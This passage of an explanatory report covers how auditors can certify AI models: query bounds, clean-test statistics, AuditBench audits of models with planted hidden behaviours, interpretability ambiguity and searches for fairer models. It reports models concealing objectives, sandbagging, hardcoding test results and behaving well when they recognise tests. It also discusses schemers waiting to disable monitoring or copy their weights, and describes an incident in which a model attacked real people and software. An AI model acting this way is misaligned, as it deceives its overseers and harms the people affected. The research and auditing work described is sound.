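Choosing the queries at random does not help, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies and the bound applies to each of them.

Shihab and colleagues then construct an environment called the *hidden branch*, where an auditor can do no better than this. The environment sends the agent down one of M long corridors at random. Every step earns a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. Policy 1 takes an unusual action throughout corridor 1 and the ordinary action everywhere else, policy 2 does the same in corridor 2, and so on. A query about corridor 7 distinguishes policy 7 from the rest but doesn't separate the other policies from one another, so b = 1.

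The policies must also differ enough to count separately. With H = 16M, any two policies are at least 0.63/M apart, while a ball of radius 1/H is 0.125/M across. No ball can cover two policies, so the capacity is exactly log₂ M.

With 1,024 candidates, the chance of success after n queries is (n + 1)/1,024, so reaching 90% takes 921 queries. With 512 candidates, it takes 460. Each extra bit of capacity roughly doubles the number of queries needed, which is the exponential growth that the paper's title refers to.

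An auditor who only wants to certify a property may need far fewer queries. If the unusual action would do harm in only ten of the 1,024 corridors, ten queries can certify that the policy is harmless, even though over a thousand candidates remain. But if the action would do harm in every corridor, and the class also includes a policy that never takes it, certifying that the policy is harmless takes all 1,024 queries.

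### Many routes across a grid

Identification can be easy even when there are many candidates, as Shihab and colleagues show with a second example. An agent crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one, and only the shortest routes are optimal. On an 8 × 8 grid, a shortest route is seven moves right and seven moves down in any order, so there are 3,432 shortest routes. The auditor asks what the policy does in the starting square, follows that move to the next square and asks again. After 14 queries, the auditor knows the whole route.

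Half the routes start by going right and half by going down, so the first answer eliminates 1,716 candidates. No method can guarantee identifying the correct route with fewer than 12 yes-or-no answers, because 11 answers can distinguish at most 2,048 candidates.

| Environment | Candidates | log₂ of candidates | Sparsity b | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden branch | 16 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Hidden branch | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 921 |
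| 4 × 4 grid | 20 | 4.3 | at least 10 | 6 |
| 8 × 8 grid | 3,432 | 11.7 | at least 1,716 | 14 |

The hidden-branch figures are for a 90% chance of success, while the grid figures are for certainty. A large Rashomon set therefore makes it hard to identify the right candidate only when each candidate differs from the rest in few places.

### When each answer is only a sample

Auditors of a language model often see one sampled response at a time, not the probability of every response. Shihab and colleagues model this with M trigger states. A normal model takes an action with probability p₀ in every state, while an anomalous model takes it with probability p₁ in one of them. Let β be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' action probabilities in that state, which measures how much each sample from that state helps distinguish the models. Detecting the anomaly takes on the order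 of M/β samples, because an auditor who spreads n samples over M states takes only about n/M from the state where the models differ.

In one case that Shihab and colleagues consider, there are 1,024 possible triggers, and the anomaly raises the probability of the action from 50% to 58%. The auditor needs about 160,000 samples, ignoring constant factors, or 156 for each trigger. With 156 samples, the observed frequency has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the eight-point shift is two standard errors. But about 23 normal triggers would exceed 58% by chance. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a cautious scan that avoids such false alarms needs about 5.5 million samples. Halving the shift would quadruple both totals.

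### Working from a known list

Identification is straightforward if the auditor has a list of candidates and a set of queries to which no two candidates give all the same answers. The auditor makes all the queries and looks up which candidate gives the answers observed. Shihab and colleagues prove that this works even if the deployed policy is not on the list, as long as some listed candidate gives the same answers to those queries and has nearly the same occupancy.

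They conclude that the difficulty is compiling the list. Their example suggests this is only part of it, because the hidden-branch auditor has a complete list and still needs 921 queries. A short test also requires queries that each separate many candidates.

Different versions of commercial and open language models meet both conditions. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) needed as few as eight exchanges to identify, with over 95% accuracy, which of 42 versions an application was using. The versions respond in recognisably different ways to many kinds of prompt, so each response can rule out many versions.

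A list of candidates can also support a certificate. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with several causal descriptions of a system that fit the same observations. They repeatedly choose an intervention for which the remaining descriptions predict different results, carry it out and discard the descriptions that were wrong. They stop when all the remaining descriptions make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen size, even if several descriptions are left.

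They tried this on networks that read images of three coloured digits, where each digit's colour tracked its size. The networks made no errors on held-out images of this kind. But when they edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with the digits' shapes 26% of the time, which would be expected if some networks were reading the colour. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

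Every certificate was correct when the true description was on the list. But some networks bypassed an internal unit that every listed description relied on. Certificates about interventions on that unit could then be wrong without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. An auditor who works from a list therefore needs to reserve some tests for checking the list.

### What a clean test record supports

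When an auditor has no list of candidates, the only evidence may be that a model passed every test. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests with no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

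Three thousand clean tests therefore support a failure rate below 0.1%, which may not be reassuring for a widely used model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce a million failures daily. Supporting a rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean tests.

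If harm requires several failures at once, auditors can add up the clean tests of each failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes an earlier bound that does this without assuming the failures are independent. For example, 1,500 clean tests of each of two necessary failures support the same 0.1% limit as 3,000 clean tests of the whole system.

The 3/n rule holds only for situations like those tested. If a model misbehaves only on Fridays and every test takes place on a Monday, a million clean tests give no evidence of how it behaves on Fridays.

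Both the rule and this exception follow from a general result by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. Suppose an auditor wants a procedure that will eventually certify a true claim but has at most a probability α of certifying a false one. The average number of tests is at least

ln(1/α) / K

where K is the average information per test that separates the actual system from the closest one for which the claim is false. Take a model that never fails and the claim that its failure rate is below p. The closest system that falsifies the claim fails with probability p, and K is −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. With α = 0.05, the bound is again about 3/p. In the Friday example K is zero, so no number of Monday tests is enough.

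Auditors can reduce the number of tests by getting more information from each one. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful response to each query, even if the model has not produced one, and extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

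*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for auditors who can alter a model's internal activity. They create an unsafe version that produces harmful responses more often, sample from it, and weight each response by how likely the original model would be to give it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. If 500 samples from the original model contained no harmful responses, they would support only an upper limit of 0.6% on their probability. Both methods require the auditor to know which behaviour to look for, and the forecasts also assume that deployment queries resemble the test queries.

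### Do motivations resemble the hidden branch or the grid?

Some motivations, such as reward-seeking, should be easy to detect because they affect many choices. Højmark and colleagues found an effect in the late version of o3 so large that a handful of trials would be enough to detect it, once someone had thought of the test and built it.

The retrained BERT copies fall between the two examples, because they differed greatly on sentences that swapped subject and object but little on most others. An auditor who tested them on such sentences could tell many of the copies apart at once.

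A planted trigger is much more like the hidden branch, because whoever plants it can choose any input to set it off. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant behaviour that no efficient black-box test will find. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce such an arbitrary trigger.

A schemer might also misbehave only rarely, but it would act when it expected to succeed rather than on an arbitrary trigger. It might, for instance, wait until it could switch off its monitoring or copy its own weights. An auditor can list many such situations in advance, so the task looks more like checking ten dangerous corridors than searching all 1,024.

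But the hidden-branch auditor always learns what the policy would do in the state it checks. An auditor of a language model usually has to stage the opportunity, and a model that notices may behave differently when the opportunity is real. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves that if a model can respond to signs of testing, passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it is one of the models that comply under those tests. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt clearly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. This shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that training often produces them.

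If a schemer can recognise every staged test, running more of them will not help, but looking inside the model might. He and colleagues built two small networks with different wiring whose outputs were identical at the delay they tested, so tests of inputs and outputs at that delay could not tell them apart. Recording a single internal unit did, reaching odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average. But they knew both designs and could calculate what the unit would do in each. Nobody has a comparable description of how a schemer's internal activity would differ from that of a model with the intended motivation.

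## How well do present alignment audits recover what a model is pursuing?

Auditors can often find a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model, but their success depends heavily on how the researchers planted it. In AuditBench, a set of test models released in February 2026, AI auditors identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. A motivation that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find, and the auditor would have no known answer to check a finding against.

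### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective or behaviour, and people who don't know what it is try to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues used a model with a reward-hacking objective (it aimed to score well by exploiting flaws in the grading) and trained it to conceal this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams investigating the model found the objective.

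Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. If each team had the same chance of success, that result would be compatible with any chance from about 19% to 99%. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another game, in which models deliberately did badly on ability tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

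A person can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, were obvious. Others, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in particular contexts.

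The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a method that also penalised confessions. Combining these options gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, for a total of 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation it could talk to the model and, in most set-ups, use one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

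### What the tools recovered

Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor gets text out of the model. *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *Prefilling* forces it to start its answer with words the auditor has chosen. The table gives average success rates over all the models.

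| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, worked by the auditor | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second AI model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second AI model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second AI model | Black-box | 51.6% |
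| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The same three tools were useless when the auditor had to operate them itself, but very useful when a second model wrote many varied prompts. The auditor never used plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

Steering adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity. Steering towards honesty made the audits worse because the models often claimed misalignment they did not have, and the auditor then pursued false leads. The other white-box tools included *sparse autoencoders*, which break internal activity into patterns that people can label, and *activation oracles*, models trained to describe that activity in words.

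White-box tools helped on some models. When the researchers trained models on documents and used the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference when the researchers used demonstrations with the same weaker training. When the training also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points.

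One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked up patterns related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to check a hypothesis than to think of the right one. An auditor who starts with a list of candidates, as in some of the query problems described earlier, doesn't have to think of the hypothesis.

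A good clue can make an audit much more likely to succeed. One set of models criticised AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. On one version, ordinary conversation found this in one attempt out of 16, a sparse autoencoder in eight and an activation oracle in 14. Another set gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped with these models, but user sampling with a second model's prompts found the behaviour in 15 and 14 attempts out of 16 on two versions. It worked because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed a trigger that was otherwise hard to guess.

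### Why some models were harder to audit

Auditors succeeded most often on models that had learned from documents and had weaker training against confession, with an average success rate of 51.3% across the tools. The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confession. On those models, nine of the 12 extra tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

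The best tool, text completion with a second model's prompts, shows the same split. It succeeded on 58.0% of attempts overall, but on 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of only about 31% for the two groups trained on demonstrations. Continuing raw text resembles the way the first two groups learned their behaviour, so the tool may partly have recovered traces of the training documents. A motivation that developed in ordinary training would not have come from such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer internal traces than behaviour that emerges more gradually.

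The scoring also doesn't require auditors to identify a motivation. An auditor succeeds by reporting that a model always flatters the user, whether the model does so to please people, to earn reward or from habit. The game that Marks and colleagues ran was a closer test of whether audits recover what a model is pursuing, because auditors had to find a hidden objective.

Later 2026 studies confirm that audit results depend on what is hidden. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of clinical models with planted biases. Auditors recovered racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias. Black-box audits tended to succeed more on models that put their bias into words more often (correlation 0.79).

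White-box tools have improved since AuditBench. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Auditors with this tool did better on a deliberately misaligned model than auditors with the alternatives, and could succeed without seeing that model's training data. However, the training rewards descriptions for preserving enough information to reconstruct the activity, and does not directly reward them for being true.

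### Auditing without an answer key

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the auditor always submits ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often an audit finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it raises a false alarm about a model without one. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 3.3 has quirks of its own, so an auditor may report a real fault and still be scored as wrong.

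In a real audit, finding nothing may mean that nothing is there. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and that an audit finds it 35.5% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The audit will clear all 900 models without a hidden behaviour and about 64 of the 100 with one, so 6.7% of the cleared models will still have one, down from 10% before the audit. That share would be 4.5% at a success rate of 58.0%, and 8.0% at the 22.2% rate for the hardest models, so for those models a clean result would hardly change the estimated chance of a hidden behaviour.

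The cause of a fault may be unclear even when the fault is obvious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

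*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident, trying to slip harmful code into software that other people use. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. If that belief explained the attacks, they should have stopped when the model thought the targets were real.

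The investigators recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about its situation. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. This counts against the milder explanation but does not settle the matter, because the model's answer to a direct question may not match what it was relying on when it attacked. The investigators also found similar behaviour in models from other companies, so the problem may not be limited to one training run.

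### What access to the weights changes

Many different models could have given the answers that a black-box auditor sees. An auditor with the weights knows exactly which model gave them and can calculate its response to any input, but how to explain that model remains ambiguous.

We can understand a thermometer model by reading its two weights, but we can't understand a language model just by reading its billions of weights. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find a simpler procedure that a network carries out, and the parts of the network, called *circuits*, that perform it.

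Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual standards pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on.

They first found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then read each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", and kept every reading that fitted the unit's activity. This left an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

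The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR. They looked for places in the network where changing the activity had the same effect as changing the corresponding step of a procedure. Both procedures matched perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the denser circuits. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

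### How interventions can rank explanations

Many of these explanations predict different results when an auditor edits the network or gives it new inputs. Suppose a network computes XOR by two routes. For inputs A and B, the first route calculates |A − B|. The second adds the inputs to get s and calculates s − 2 × max(0, s − 1), which amounts to "at least one, but not both". The network averages the two results and outputs yes if the average is above 0.25.

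Either route alone gives the right answer for all four combinations of 0 and 1. An auditor could therefore explain the network by either route, and both explanations would pass every ordinary test.

| Test | Prediction if only route 1 matters | Prediction if only route 2 matters | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four ordinary inputs | Correct answers | Correct answers | Correct answers |
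| A = 1, B = 0, with route 1 set to 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A = 1, B = 0, with route 2 set to 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each explanation fails at least one test, but an explanation that includes both routes passes them all. The edits and the new input are tests that distinguish between explanations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic response to their own results, which is that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Preferring the simplest explanation would not be enough to choose between the two, and it did not single out one explanation of the network in the XOR experiments either.

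*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this reply into a procedure in which researchers state which questions an explanation is meant to answer, including questions about interventions, and measure how often it answers them correctly. They also apply their method to a network with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to find social emotions in a dead fish. In a similar demonstration, a simple classifier could partly tell positive from negative film reviews using the internal activity of an untrained BERT.

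An auditor therefore needs to know whether the explanations that fit disagree about something dangerous, more than how many there are. The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that did the same job in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. If a company gave a regulator one of these circuits as evidence, the content of that evidence would depend on its analyst's choices.

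Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured the problem directly in three language models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with the values they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as Simba. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

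Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer, so more than one set of neurons could be said to produce it. Such alternatives seemed less common when the model was confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a weak control can mislead. Switching off 12 neurons cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the 12 neurons the values they had for other capitals also had almost no effect. The model depended on their activity, but that activity hardly varied between questions, so there was no sign that the neurons held information about any particular capital. An auditor who finds that switching off certain neurons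 reduces deception should run the same swap test before calling them deception neurons.

### How readable are individual neurons?

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers long thought. Researchers had believed that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which would make any explanation built from them hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata) treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included.

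Testing whether a description predicts a neuron's activity is stricter than judging whether it sounds right. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with values simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

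In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. This comparison requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model.

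A model can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needs about 20 times as many neurons. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A motivation that affects many decisions might involve many more, and an auditor who could read each one would still have to work out how they combine into a choice.

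### Models that notice the test

A separating test can fail if a schemer recognises it as a test and behaves well for that reason. The ability to recognise tests is called *test awareness*, or evaluation awareness.

In tests described in UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figures cover whether models act on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with white-box tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

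Suppose a schemer recognises 96% of alignment tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in the rest. If the tests are independent, it passes ten of them with probability 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. A model with the intended motivation passes all ten. Ten clean results therefore reduce the odds that the model is a schemer by only a third, and it takes 74 to reduce them to a twentieth of their original value. If the tests share a feature that reveals them as tests, even 74 may not be enough.

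Models may also recognise a test without changing what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same anyway. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. Similarly, cheema's complaint about the 43% is that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the audit.

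The same difficulty arose in the Mythos 5 investigation. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Both explanations fit the observed behaviour, but they have opposite implications for deployment.

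Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour, because a scheming model has no obvious reason to misbehave when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation.

Auditors with white-box access can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Because they had trained the difference into the model, they knew what behaviour a successful adjustment should produce. An auditor who did not know a model's motivation could not be sure that the adjustment had removed the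 awareness completely, or that it had changed nothing else.

Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason for Anthropic's turn towards white-box monitoring.

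### How developers and governments use audits

Developers now audit their strongest models before release and publish the results in system cards or risk reports, which mostly give a judgement about risk and the tests behind it. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Such a rating can rest on safeguards and limited opportunities as well as on the model's behaviour, so it is a weaker claim than saying the model has the intended motivation.

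Outside evaluators have been more explicit about how little a clean result can establish. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. According to the system card, quoted by Ivanov in *igor ivanov s shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing. But the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Apollo declined to issue an assessment.

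In UK AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI called this encouraging but not enough to conclude that the models would never undermine such work in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the tests and the tests covered only a limited number of scenarios.

Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with test awareness. Some evaluators have since gained more access. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. These evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI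 can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor can check whether a company has such controls and follows them without knowing what its models are pursuing, so that kind of audit would certify the company's procedures but not its models' motivations.

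## Can developers choose or train models that are easier to certify?

Developers of simple prediction models can often choose one that is easier to certify without losing much accuracy, because a set of equally good models may include some that are simple or fair. Choosing a model for its motivation is harder, because motivations can't be measured as directly as approval rates. Developers can use training to rule out some unwanted motivations before an audit. They can also retrain a model until it passes the audit, but passing may then be weaker evidence about its motivations than it seems.

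### When a simple model is good enough

Rudin and colleagues argue that multiplicity is mostly good news. On the credit data from FICO, a decision tree with seven leaves is right about 72% of the time, and seven other methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, scored between 69.7% and 73.8%. An auditor can read the whole tree, which contains only six questions. The data came from a competition to explain black-box models, whose organisers had thought that no model of these data could be both accurate and easy to understand.

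If an algorithm has listed every good tree, an analyst can pick out those that meet a further requirement, for example that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise. A regulator can also use the list to check a company's claim that no fairer tree is as accurate.

Semenova and colleagues give conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simple models. Suppose every good model has a simple model within a distance δ, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. Replacing a good model with its simple neighbour then adds at most Kδ to the loss. So any model whose loss is at least Kδ below the set's limit has a simple neighbour that is also in the set. If the set contains 50 such models, all more than 2δ apart, no two can share a simple neighbour, so the set must contain at least 50 simple models.

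"Simple" here means only that the model belongs to a smaller class. For example, a function with only ten possible outputs can match any function with outputs between 0 and 1 to within 0.05. If the loss is the average absolute error, K is 1, so the ten-output function's loss is at most 0.05 higher. But the rule that assigns outputs to inputs may be as complicated as the original function. Semenova and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

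Rudin and colleagues are optimistic mainly about tables of noisy data, such as loan or bail records. They point out that the set of equally good models can be extremely small when a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Copying a complex model with a simple one therefore usually reduces accuracy, and a company that tried to replace a language model with a readable imitation would face this problem. No theorem shows that every well-performing AI system has a safe system close to it. Even the intended motivation can fall outside the set when the reward is flawed, as in the example of the 30 faulty coding tests.

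### The search for less discriminatory models

US discrimination law provides a precedent for choosing among equally good models. Suppose a rejected applicant shows that a lender's model approves men more often than women. The lender can reply that it needs the model to predict defaults accurately. The applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the lender's purpose equally well with a smaller gap in approval rates.

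Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that the existence of many equally accurate models puts pressure on developers to find and adopt the least discriminatory one. A developer who selects on accuracy alone leaves fairness to chance. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, but the least discriminatory one is hard to find.

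Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Classifiers with a smaller gap exist in most reasonable settings. Finding one that is equally useful is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They argue that this is unlikely to prevent useful searches in practice.

Executive Order 14281 has weakened the legal pressure in one respect, by directing federal agencies to give such cases a lower priority. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* that the written law has not changed and companies can still be liable.

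A company can also use its freedom to choose among models to hide discrimination. Black and colleagues warn that two models can make the same predictions from different features, so a company could pick the one whose features look innocent and keep the same gap in approvals between groups. An auditor who checks only which features a model uses would miss the discrimination.

### How much such searches achieve

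Removing a gap in approvals can add few errors because some decisions are close calls. If an applicant has a 52% chance of repaying, approving the loan has a 48% chance of being a mistake and refusing it has a 52% chance. Refusing instead of approving therefore adds only 0.04 expected errors.

Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants in one group and 250 of 500 in another. It could instead refuse 25 of those it approved in the first group, each with a 52% chance of repaying, and approve 25 of those it refused in the second, each with a 48% chance. Both groups would then have a 55% approval rate. Changing these 50 decisions would add two expected errors among the 1,000 applicants, raising the expected error rate by 0.2 percentage points.

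Dai and colleagues searched three data sets for the reversals that would lose the least accuracy. On German credit records and a set of health records, they could remove the whole gap by giving up less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On the Adult income data, removing the gap took just over two points. Models drawn at random from the Rashomon set were much less fair than the best ones. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, taking the fairest of 40 random models would cut the gap by about 46%.

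These results are somewhat idealised. Dai and colleagues count every possible list of decisions as a model, even if no usable rule would produce it. Their direct search also uses each person's group membership, and legal scholars disagree about when developers may do that.

Most developers can only retrain and keep the fairest model, so they need to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, compare the cost of training one more model with the expected reduction in the gap between groups. If a training run costs $1,000 and narrowing the gap by one percentage point is worth $100,000, the developer should stop once the expected reduction falls below 0.01 points. The paper's algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper bound on that reduction. The bound holds with high probability even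 though the developer decides when to stop after seeing the results.

On credit and housing data, the improvement per model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. The bound can show a court that more retraining of the same kind is unlikely to help, but it can't rule out a fairer model, since different features or data might produce one.

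Jain and colleagues show how much a search can miss. In their healthcare study, they compared the number of chronic illnesses among the Black patients a model selected for extra care with the number among the white patients it selected. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients were sicker, which suggests that Black patients had to meet a higher bar. Four sampling methods found no ratio below about 1.2, but a selection with a ratio of about 0.9 would have included just as many qualified patients. However, the researchers constructed that selection using patients' actual illnesses in the following year, which a hospital could not have known in advance.

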